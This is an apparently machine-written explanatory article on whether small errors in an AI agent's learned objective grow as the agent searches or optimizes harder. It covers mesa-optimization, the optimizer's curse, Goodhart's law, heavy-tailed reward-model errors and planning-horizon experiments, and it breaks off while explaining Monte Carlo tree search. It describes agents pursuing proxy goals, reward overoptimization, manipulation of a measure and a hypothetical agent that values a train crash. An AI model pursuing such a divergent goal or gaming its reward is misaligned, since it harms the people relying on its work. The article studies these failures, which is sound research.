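# Do small errors in a learned goal grow when an agent searches harder?

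## Approximate alignment and the prediction about stronger search

In AI safety research, a system is approximately aligned if it has learned almost, but not exactly, the goal that its training rewarded. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced approximate alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as one of several ways a neural network can do well in training and still aim at something else. Other writers have predicted that a small error in a goal does little harm while a system considers few options, and more harm as it considers more of them. If they are right, a goal that is good enough today may stop being good enough when the same system gets more time to think.

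The problem arises because engineers train a neural network instead of writing a goal into it. They choose a training criterion, such as points in a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well. That criterion is the intended objective (the "base objective" of the 2019 paper). The resulting network may be only a set of useful habits, or it may also contain a search process that compares possible outputs or plans and picks the one that scores best by some standard stored inside the network. That standard is the learned objective, or "mesa-objective". Whether a system has one depends on its internal workings, not its effects. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but has no learned objective, because it does not search.

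Training ranks networks by their behaviour, without directly checking the objective they learn. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent scores the same whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the goal of reaching something red would still navigate competently, but to a red object instead of a door. They treat whether the training criterion captures what people want as a separate question, which they call outer alignment.

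### Approximate, proxy and suboptimality alignment

The 2019 paper calls a learned objective "pseudo-aligned" if it agrees with the intended one on past training data but not robustly elsewhere. It describes three kinds of pseudo-alignment. Hubinger still used these three in a later post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, and added two more.

In proxy alignment, the system pursues a quantity that happens to correlate with the intended one during training. For example, a cleaning robot's learned objective might be the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. As long as the easiest dust to get is on the floor, the robot cleans the floor. If it finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

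In approximate alignment, the learned and intended objectives are roughly the same function. They differ because the network has to represent the objective internally, whereas a programmer could have written it down exactly. If the intended objective is too complicated for the network to represent, even the best-aligned version of that network will have some error. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a network that could represent the objective exactly is more likely to end up with an approximation if the exact version is hard to represent. A larger network should therefore have less error, although they suspect that it is also more likely to learn to search in the first place.

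In suboptimality alignment, the learned objective can be badly wrong, and the system behaves well only because its reasoning is limited. The paper gives the example of a robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly predicts that dirt ceases to exist once cleaned up. The robot cleans well until its model of the world improves. In another example, a system has a simple strategy that serves the intended objective and a complicated one that does not. It behaves well until it has run long enough to discover the complicated strategy.

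In that example, more search turns good behaviour into bad even though the error in the goal was never small. So the fact that an agent gets worse when it thinks for longer does not by itself show that it is approximately aligned.

### The parts of a planning agent

Suppose a robot carries boxes of glassware through a warehouse. The intended objective gives it a point for every box that arrives and subtracts one for every broken glass. The robot chooses its moves by planning, which requires several parts.

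The world model predicts what each move leads to. In chess the rules determine this, but a warehouse robot would have to learn most of it from experience. Search uses the world model to simulate sequences of moves. It cannot try them all, because with ten possible moves at each step there are already a million sequences of six moves. A policy prior, which is a network's first guess at good moves, therefore directs the search towards promising ones. The search usually has to stop long before the last box has arrived, so a learned value function estimates the total reward still to come from that point.

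For a plan of n moves, the robot adds these up:

own score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Each r is the reward that the learned objective assigns to one predicted step. sₙ is the situation the world model predicts after n moves, and V is the value function's estimate of that situation's worth. The factor γ, a number slightly below one, gives later rewards less weight. The robot carries out the first move of the plan with the highest own score, observes the result and plans again. A plan's true value is what it would actually achieve, as measured by the intended objective. The robot can increase its search effort by comparing more sequences of the same length or by looking further ahead.

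The best programs for chess, Go and shogi in 2019 combined a hand-written tree search with learned rules of thumb to guide it, as Hubinger and colleagues note. They worry mainly about networks that learn to search without anyone intending it, but writing the search by hand doesn't protect against a faulty goal. They consider a design in which a network learns to predict the intended objective and a powerful hand-written search maximizes the prediction. They argue that this design removes some sources of pseudo-alignment, but that the training data still don't determine what the network will predict in unfamiliar situations.

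### Where an error can sit

Suppose the warehouse robot takes a steep ramp and some glasses crack. The fault may lie in the goal. Perhaps the network that assigns rewards cannot distinguish a hairline crack from sound glass, so cracked glasses count as safely delivered. Or the world model may be wrong about the ramp, so the robot scores cracked glasses correctly but predicts no cracks. Or the rewards and predictions may both be fine, but the value function overrates the foot of the ramp, for instance because few training runs passed there.

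These robots behave alike, but different repairs would fix them. An accurate forecast of the cracks changes the route of the robot with the faulty world model, but not that of the robot with the faulty goal, because its goal includes no penalty for cracks. A robot with a faulty value function does better if it can search all the way to the end of the task, because it then never uses the value function.

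The formula shows the same effect of depth. The value function's error is weighted by γⁿ, which shrinks as the robot looks further ahead, whereas an error in the rewards can enter at every step of the plan. Errors in a learned world model tend to build up with depth, because each prediction starts from the previous one. A broader search, which compares more plans of the same length, gives the robot more chances to come across a situation that the value function overrates. The effect of more search therefore depends on whether the search gets deeper or broader, and on where the error is. For example, extra depth could correct a robot whose value function is wrong but do nothing for one whose rewards are wrong.

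The value function is an awkward case because it estimates future reward, which depends on both the goal (what counts as reward) and a forecast of what will happen. Learning from faulty rewards puts the error in the goal, while too little experience with correct rewards makes the forecast bad. Both kinds of error appear as a wrong value estimate.

This matters for the evidence because most experiments on the question use games or simulated robots whose reward the researchers specified correctly, so they measure error in the value function. That error seems more like a mistaken belief than a mistaken goal, because more experience would correct the agent's value estimates while the reward it is learning to predict stayed the same. One can still argue that it is an error in the goal. Hubinger and colleagues define the learned objective as whatever criterion the system uses to choose between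 outputs, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value uses that estimate as its criterion. The experiments are still relevant, because an agent that picks the highest of many imperfect scores faces the same selection problem wherever the imperfection comes from, but they support claims about goals only through that shared mechanism.

### Where the prediction comes from

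The prediction is that when an agent has a small error in its learned objective, increasing its search effort makes its choices diverge further from the intended objective. This assumes that only the search effort changes, while the learned objective, world model, value function and policy prior stay fixed. Comparing a small network with a larger or longer-trained one does not test the prediction, because the two networks probably represent the goal differently too.

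Hubinger and colleagues do not predict that approximation error grows with stronger search. They say that it will exist wherever a network cannot represent the objective, and that the mismatch between the objectives could be arbitrarily large outside the training data. Two of their remarks come close to the prediction. They warn that unintended optimization could be dangerous if it leads a system to take extreme actions outside its intended scope, and they suggest in their conclusion that a system which is not an optimizer might not push an imperfect objective so far that it stops producing good outcomes. Both remarks contrast systems that optimize with systems that do not, rather than weak search with strong search, and neither mentions approximate alignment.

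According to one passage in the paper, an imperfect goal could even significantly improve performance on the intended objective, at least where the goal keeps a stable relationship to that objective. The imperfect goal may take less computation than the exact one, and the agent can use the computation saved to make better plans.

*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) makes the amplification claim and illustrates it with random numbers between 0 and 1. The example shows how a tiny change of target can hardly affect a weak search but reverse the result of a strong one. One rule picks the number furthest from .499, and the other picks the number furthest from .501. With ten draws, the rules behave almost identically, and each is about equally likely to pick a number near 0 or near 1. With a very large number of draws, the .499 rule almost certainly picks a number near 1 and the .501 rule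 a number near 0. The calculated probability that the .499 rule picks from the upper end is 51% with ten draws, 93% with a thousand, and practically 100% with ten thousand.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the general claim that optimization "amplifies slight differences" between what people say they want and what they really want. It treats this as a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. The effect can be gradual or sudden. In the gradual case, the chosen option predictably turns out worse than its estimate. For example, a basketball team picked for height alone will be less skilled than expected if we assume that skill keeps pace with height. In the sudden case, strong optimization reaches options unlike any on which the measure was a good guide, possibly with no warning when optimization is weaker.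 The paper discusses a gap between stated and real wishes, so applying its claim to a gap between training reward and learned objective takes an extra step. This step is small because the argument does not depend on how the wrong target came about.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, come closest to connecting approximate alignment with the prediction about stronger search. They divide a trained model's shortfall into parts, including approximation error, which comes from the network's limited capacity, the same cause the 2019 paper gives for approximate alignment. They argue that this error is never zero in practice, and they connect such errors to mathematical results in which strong optimization stays useful, becomes useless or lowers true value, depending on how the errors are distributed. They consider the harmful outcome a plausible default for general-purpose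 AI.

The argument has two weaknesses as support for a prediction about search, though. Maier and colleagues analyse optimization by training, which concentrates on models with ever higher scores, rather than an agent's search through plans after training. They also say that approximation error leaves the training objective unchanged, whereas learning from finite data alters it. Their argument therefore depends mostly on finite data and badly specified goals, and rather little on limited capacity.

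### Three readings of "divergence grows"

In Garrabrant's example, the learned objective scores a number by its distance from .499 and the intended objective scores it by its distance from .501, with larger distances scoring higher. With ten draws, the agent picks a number that is on average about 0.45 from .501. With ten thousand, it picks a number near 1, which is about 0.499 from .501, so more search improves the result by the intended objective. The best choice was a number near 0, about 0.501 away. The agent therefore ends up at the opposite end of the range from the best choice but loses only about 0.002. A drastic change in what an agent chooses is a poor guide to how much value is lost, so "divergence" needs a definition.

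Suppose a larger search keeps all the options of a smaller one and adds new ones, and the agent takes the option it scores highest. The prediction can then mean an increase in the overestimation gap, which is the amount by which the agent's own score for the chosen option exceeds its true value. It can also mean an increase in the shortfall, which is the difference in true value between the best option the agent considered and the one it took. Or it can mean a fall in the true value of the chosen option. The invented figures below, for a planning agent like the warehouse robot, show how one of these can happen without another.

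| Plans considered | Own score of chosen plan | True value of chosen plan | Best true value among plans considered | Overestimation gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 3 | 14 | 17 | 11 |

Up to a thousand plans, the gap and the shortfall both widen, but the robot keeps getting better at its job. Its owner should distrust its estimates and may regret the better plans it passed over, but has no reason to make it search less. More search does harm only in the last row.

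In this set-up, considering more options cannot lower the agent's highest score or the highest true value among them. So if the true value of the chosen option falls, the overestimation gap and the shortfall must both grow. But either one can grow without such a fall. An agent whose own scores are exactly twice the true values ranks every option correctly and always takes the best one, yet its gap grows each time it finds a better option. An agent can also have a growing shortfall and no gap, if it scores its chosen options accurately and underrates better ones.

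Doubling every reward does not change which plan is best, so a goal has no natural unit, and an overestimation gap is meaningful only when own score and true value share a scale. They usually do for a value function that predicts a known reward, but they may not for a learned objective inside a network, in which case the shortfall and the true value are safer measures. In tree search, a deeper look can also revise the score of a plan that the agent has already considered. The highest own score can then go down, so the relationship between the three readings may not hold.

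Those who worry most about small errors usually worry that true value will fall as the agent searches harder. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, describes the worry as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. This leaves open what happens with a planning budget that someone might actually set.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, by Cymbalista, Harwood, Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research, gives a formal version of this prediction. It models an optimizer as a process that shifts probability towards outcomes the agent values highly, and does so more completely as its power grows. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which makes four outcomes possible. The agent and its human supervisors agree on the value of three of them. The fourth is a crash, which the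 humans value at 0 and the agent at 1. If all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, their average value to the humans is 0.5. Under the post's illustrative smooth weighting rule, that average drops to about 0.26 at an optimizing power of 10 and approaches zero as the power grows without limit.

That error is "small" in the sense that the agent is wrong about only one outcome, although it is as wrong there as the scale allows. The post's result for continuous worlds depends on the same distinction. If training guarantees only that the two value functions rarely differ by more than some tolerance over a sample of situations, there is always some function that passes the test and is still catastrophic, because it can have a thin spike of high value at the worst possible outcome. A guarantee that the error is small everywhere would rule out the most severe cases, although the post expresses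 doubt that anyone could enforce it. The 2019 definition of approximate alignment uses the phrase "approximately the same function" without specifying which kind of closeness is meant. The theorem shows only that these catastrophic functions exist. The post describes the construction as not particularly natural and gives no estimate of how often training would produce one.

The prediction may also apply to only some of an agent's motives. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that a long-term goal that is not exactly right leads to a nearly worthless world if a system optimizes it hard enough. But a motive can also work as a filter on actions, and Carlsmith expects filters to tolerate small errors better. In Carlsmith's example, a slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough to recognize cats in new photographs, but much less likely to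 be good enough to produce the most cat-like image possible. A warehouse robot that rejects any route likely to break glass, and then takes the fastest of the rest, uses its concept of breakage only as a filter. It could still go wrong if a wide search found a fast route that breaks glass in a way the filter doesn't recognize, and Carlsmith lists this kind of workaround among the main problems for the approach.

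## What the mathematics says about small errors under strong selection

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will usually overrate it if the estimates are imperfect, even if they are right on average. Random errors make some estimates too high and others too low, and an option whose estimate is too high is more likely to be picked. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat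 It*. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions, has the same bias because it repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates.

The curse is harmless in that example because all the options are equally good. When the options differ in value, the agent can choose badly, but the curse gets weaker. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced values. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) At a spacing of three standard deviations, the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

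Suppose an agent scores N random options and picks the one with the highest score. The options' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, so on average about 92% of the winning score (1/1.09) is true value and 8% is error, regardless of N. With ten options, the chosen option has an average true value of 1.47 and an overestimation gap of 0.13. With a thousand, the true value rises to 3.10 and the gap to 0.28. The gap roughly doubles, but the agent is much better off, so it should search as hard as its resources allow.

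Now suppose the scores are exactly right, except that one option in 10,000 is worth 0 and the agent scores it at 10. The average error is only 0.001, compared with a typical error of about 0.24 in the previous case. The agent does well unless it comes across one of these overrated options, in which case it always takes one. The chance that N options include none of them is 0.9999 to the power N, which is 99.9% for ten options, 37% for 10,000 and practically zero for 100,000.

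| Options considered | True value with small errors everywhere | Gap | True value with a rare large error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.13 | 1.54 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.22 | 2.48 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.10 | 0.28 | 2.93 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.69 | 0.33 | 1.42 | 6.32 |
| 100,000 | 4.20 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

With up to a hundred options, the agent with the rare error does slightly better than the other one. Someone who tested both at that level of search would pick the wrong agent to scale up.

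Small errors everywhere produce the gradual form of Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, while rare large errors produce the sudden form, which they call extremal Goodhart. In the example, a high score is excellent evidence of a high true value up to a score of about 5, but any option that scores 10 is worthless. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

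Two further variants are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising the measure directly does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fits curves to this kind of failure in language models and gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. In adversarial Goodhart, the system being judged manipulates the measure.

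A fairly simple remedy for regressional Goodhart is to pull every score towards the average in proportion to how unreliable it is. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a paper published a year later. For the agent with small errors everywhere, this means multiplying each score by 0.92. That removes the gap but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice. The correction changes choices only if some scores are less reliable than others and the agent knows which. It would not help the agent with the rare large error unless that agent already suspected scores near 10.

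### Heavy tails and KL divergence

The rare error above was an invention. A more general question is which kinds of error make strong selection useless, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, answer it for the method that developers commonly use to train language models on human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

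KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if P often produces outcomes that are very rare under Q. For example, suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 tries, the trained model gives it once in ten, and all other answers keep their relative frequencies. The KL divergence is then about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

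Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true value plus error. They show that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and no more true value than the original model. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of exceeding a given level shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the level rises. With such errors, developers cannot rely on a small KL divergence to keep the model where the reward model is reliable.

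A policy can raise its average reward a lot while staying close to the original model by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the original model's error exceeds any level t ≥ 1 with probability 1/t³. A policy could behave like the original model except for one time in 100,000, when it produces an output with an error above a million. These rare outputs add at least 10 to the average reward, but the policy's KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

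The same paper analyses a form of selection that looks more like search, in which the agent accepts only options that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, true value grows without limit if it has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and has sufficiently light tails. If the error has heavy tails, and sufficiently heavier ones than the true value, the accepted options end up no better than a random option. The tails matter because extreme scores arise in whichever way is least unlikely. When errors and true values are both normal with equal spread, a score of 10 most likely combines a true value of 5 with an error of 5, because it is far rarer for either one to reach 10 alone. When the error has heavy tails, an extreme score is more likely to come from a single huge error.

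El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. The effect is weak when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but when it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

In Kwa and colleagues' result for independent errors, strong selection is useless but not harmful, because the agent ends up with an average option. The agent does worse than choosing at random only if the errors favour bad options. If the overrated option in the earlier example were worth −5 instead of 0, the agent's average result with 10,000 options would be about −1.7 instead of 1.42. The agent that wrongly valued the railway crash at 1 made this kind of error, as does a warehouse robot that can't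 see a hairline crack.

Whether a fall in true value lasts also depends on whether the errors are related to true value. Suppose the agent overrates one option in 10,000 by 10 points, and the true values of these options are distributed like the rest. The average true value of the agent's choice then falls to about 0.9 when it searches around 30,000 options, but recovers to about 2.5 at a million. With a million options, about a hundred are overrated, and because the agent overrates them all equally, it picks the best of them.

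So light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that the true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scores are exact for options with true values above 1 or below −1, and have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre options in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, yet an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error. They give the limiting true value as 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. With either limit, the true value stops growing however strict the selection becomes.

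Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal for 30,000 random token sequences on the smaller model and for 16,000 sequences from a chat model on the larger one. The larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Other experiments had found that true quality falls under strong optimization, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in reward models depend on true value, which would explain the fall without heavy tails.

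### A ceiling on the damage from small reward errors

If the error in the agent's rewards is small everywhere, more search can only do limited damage. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the learned reward never differs from the intended one by more than e in any situation the agent could reach. The agent predicts consequences correctly and adds up rewards over an unlimited future, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. For a plan p, let S(p) be the agent's own score and T(p) the true value. The reward at the first step is off by at most e, which contributes e to the difference between them, the second step contributes at most γe, and so on:

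|S(p) − T(p)| ≤ e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

Now let a be the plan the agent takes and b the best plan, by the intended objective, among those it considered. Then:

T(b) ≤ S(b) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ S(a) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ T(a) + 2e/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because the agent chose a, so it scored a at least as high as b. The shortfall is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ). *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves this bound and shows that it is tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds in every environment.

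An agent that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step would collect 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the shortfall is at most 2e times that total. For example, if e is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the agent loses at most 2 out of 100.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of plans. Since adding plans can't make the best available one worse, the true value of the chosen plan can fall by at most 2e/(1 − γ) in total, however hard the agent searches. More search can still turn small errors into larger losses, but only up to this limit. The limit doesn't help with the rare overrated option, because the error there is enormous where it occurs. In that example e would have to be 10, which makes the limit too high to rule anything out.

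Random errors can add up over a long plan. Tětek and colleagues consider rewards that are off by e in a random direction at every step. They construct an environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a better and a slightly worse action. The errors sometimes make the two look equal, so the agent loses e/(2(1 − γ)) on average, a quarter of the worst case.

An error in the world model can cause a much larger loss than an error in the rewards. If the rewards are right but the probabilities the agent gives to what happens next are off by up to 1 percentage point, then with γ at 0.99 the ceiling on the loss from Tětek and colleagues is about 99.5 out of a possible 100, compared with 2 for a reward error of 0.01. The true worst case could be lower, but by no more than half. The loss can be this large because, for example, an irreversible accident that the agent doesn't foresee, with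 a 1% chance at each step, is more likely than not to happen within a hundred steps.

A value function adds its own term. If the robot adds up rewards for n steps and then relies on a value function that is off by at most d, the same argument limits the shortfall of the plan it picks to

2e(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + 2γⁿd

Looking further ahead therefore lowers the ceiling if d is larger than e/(1 − γ), and raises it if d is smaller.

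Tětek and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that can rewrite themselves. For these agents too, a slightly wrong goal was the milder problem. An agent that optimizes such a goal perfectly has no reason to change itself in ways that are worse by that goal, so the limit on its losses stays the same. But an agent that has the right goal and sometimes makes slightly bad choices may also make one about its own design. In the worst case, its losses then grow exponentially with time until no value is left.

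### When one wrong reward is enough

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) appears to show the opposite. In its example, a wrong reward in a single situation leads to the worst possible outcome. The agent starts in a common state, where it gets a reward of 0 and has to wait for an opportunity. When one comes, the agent moves to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M, and then return to the common state. It can also stay on the stepping stone and get −1 at every step.

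If M is 100 and the average wait is 1,000 steps, an agent that always goes on to the goal earns 99 in about 1,002 steps, or roughly 0.1 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it is 5 instead of −1. Under that reward, going on to the goal earns 105 per round, still only about 0.1 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible.

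The ceiling still holds in this case, but it is too high to be of any use. The error on the stepping stone is 6, so the bound allows a loss of up to 12 per step, and the actual loss is about 1.1. What differs is the assumption about what counts as small. An error of 6 is small beside the goal's reward of 100, but it is about 60 times as large as the best average reward the agent can achieve. The fraction 2e compares the loss to an agent that gets the highest reward at every step, which is impossible here because of the long wait. For the bound to guarantee good behaviour, the error has to be small relative to what the agent can actually earn. (Marklund and colleagues use average reward instead of discounted reward, but this isn't the cause, since the bound works out at 2e per step in both cases.)

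The same example shows how looking further ahead can do harm. With this faulty reward and a γ of 0.9, the agent values staying put at 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Moving on brings 5 now and 100 a step later, worth 95 together, so the agent correctly goes to the goal. With a γ of 0.99, staying is worth 500 and moving on only about 104, so it stays. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.95. The reward error is the same throughout, so the behavior changes only because the agent gives more weight to the future.

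This type of error could plausibly arise because people often choose things as a means to something else, as when someone eats vegetables for their health. If the designers of a reward model assume that each choice reveals what a person values for its own sake, the model will learn to reward the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps and take future benefits into account, a standard method of learning rewards recovers the long-term value of each situation instead of its reward. In their example, a slight mixture of the two leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect the problem in environments where the most rewarding situations are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding situation is easy to stay in. They say their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real systems.

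### A geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains more generally why true reward may first rise and then fall. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. With these frequencies as coordinates, every policy is a point, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. To get a policy's return, multiply each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation, then add the results. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return. The intended and learned rewards correspond to two directions with an angle between them.

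Suppose a walker in a walled field wants to get as far north as possible, but follows a compass that points 30 degrees east of north. In the open field, the walker makes good progress north, and any compass error below 90 degrees would still allow some. When the walker reaches a wall, they have to slide along it. If the wall runs at 20 degrees to the east–west line, with its eastern end further south, sliding east counts as progress by the compass but takes the walker south. If the compass were off by less than 20 degrees, the walker would slide west along the same wall and keep moving north. A small change in the error can therefore reverse the outcome, but only once the walker has reached the wall.

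As a policy is optimized, it moves through the set of possible policies and repeatedly meets the set's boundaries. Karwowski and colleagues show that the learned reward rises more and more slowly, because each new boundary is closer to perpendicular to the direction in which that reward increases. Such boundaries are also the most likely to turn the policy's path in a direction that lowers the intended reward, so the risk of lowering it increases with optimization pressure. Marklund's example has the same geometry. The long wait makes the set of possible policies nearly flat, so a slight change in the reward's direction is enough to change which corner of the set scores highest.

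Karwowski and colleagues then tested how often this happens in simulation. They generated small environments, such as grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of states, and drew pairs of random reward functions. One was the true reward, and blends of the two were the faulty versions. They increased optimization pressure by gradually weakening the regularization that keeps behaviour partly random. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward ended up below its earlier peak. The falls tended to be larger when the angle between the true and faulty rewards was larger (a correlation of 0.29).

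The falls were also only slightly less severe for short-sighted agents (those with a lower γ). The correlation was 0.07, and the fitted line implies that raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the average fall by about 0.7% of the range between the worst and best policies. The large effect of foresight in the stepping-stone example therefore doesn't seem typical of random environments.

The faulty rewards ranged from nearly correct to unrelated to the true reward. Many of the errors were therefore large, so the 19.3% figure doesn't estimate how often small errors cause harm. The study also varied the randomness of a policy computed by an exact method, whereas a planning agent varies how many options it considers. The study is good evidence for the general mechanism, and it also shows that strong optimization of a wrong reward usually didn't lower true reward in these environments.

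A designer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can also use it to decide when to stop optimizing, which is as soon as the learned reward rises too slowly to guarantee that the intended one is still rising. In the simulations, this rule prevented every fall in the intended reward. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment, because it stops optimization when the intended reward might start to fall, even if it is still rising.

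### Inaccurate world models and short horizons

Because the ceiling for world-model errors is large, an agent with a poor model might do better to look less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this is often true, even with unlimited computation. They separate the discount factor that defines the task from the one the agent uses for planning. Setting the planning factor below the task's factor makes the agent more short-sighted than the task requires.

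Their bound on the resulting loss has two terms. The first is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which disappears as the planning discount approaches the true one. The second is the loss from planning with a model estimated from limited data, which grows as the agent looks further ahead. The sum is usually lowest at an intermediate horizon, and the best horizon gets longer as the data improve.

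The second term grows partly because a longer horizon increases the number of policies that could be best under some world model. An agent that knows the rewards and cares only about the next one has just one best policy, whatever its world model predicts. As it gives more weight to the future, more policies could be best under some model, until almost every policy could be. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because with more candidate policies, it is more likely that one looks good only because of a mistake in the model.

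Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, in which the agent estimated both rewards and consequences from 5 to 50 short samples of experience. The true discount was 0.99, but the best planning discount was below 0.65 on average for every amount of data, and it rose with more data. They found the same pattern in tree search on a benchmark called RockSample, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. A medium search depth gave the best results, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations went from 5,000 to 100,000. Deeper search did harm here because the agent spread a fixed number of simulations over longer futures, so running more simulations was part of the remedy.

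Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with random environments and extended the argument to any restriction on the policies an agent may consider. A larger set contains better policies, but also more that exploit mistakes in the model. Making the agent plan as if some of its actions would be random worked about as well as shortening its horizon. They also found that the bound is loose. For these environments, following it would mean considering only immediate rewards with fewer than about 50,000 samples of each action in each state. In the experiments, a moderate horizon was best even with a few short trajectories.

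These results are a clear example of more foresight leading to worse outcomes, although the agent is mostly wrong about the consequences of its actions rather than about its goal.

### Why average accuracy says little

Maier and colleagues consider harm from strong optimization a plausible default. They argue that unless someone can describe a trained system's errors mathematically, nobody can tell whether those errors would cause a collapse under strong optimization, or predict where the collapse would begin. The second claim is convincing. A developer who tested the agent with the rare large error on 1,000 random options would have a 90% chance of finding no error, even though searching 100,000 options almost always ruins the result.

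The argument that collapse is therefore the default is weaker. In some cases covered by the same mathematics, stronger search keeps helping despite much larger average errors, and in others the damage can never exceed a small ceiling. Which case a trained system resembles depends much less on the average size of its errors than on where they occur and how large the rare ones get. For a planning agent, the most important error is the largest one among the options its search can reach, relative to what the agent can realistically achieve.

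## Experiments that vary how much a game-playing agent plans

Game-playing programs allow a fairly clean test of the prediction. Researchers can train a program once, freeze its networks and change only how much it plans before each move. The rules of the game set the reward, so researchers can also measure the true value of what the program achieves. Most of these programs plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which engineers write by hand, rather than with a method the network has learned by itself.

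### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures that starts from the current position. It usually adds one position at a time, and each addition counts as one simulation. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, divide a simulation into three steps:

1. Selection: from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree. At each point it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the move's average value so far and a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
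2. Evaluation: when the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and estimates its value. The estimate can come from random play to the end of the game, a handwritten formula or a neural network.
3. Backpropagation: the program adds the new estimate to the running average of every position it passed through on the way.

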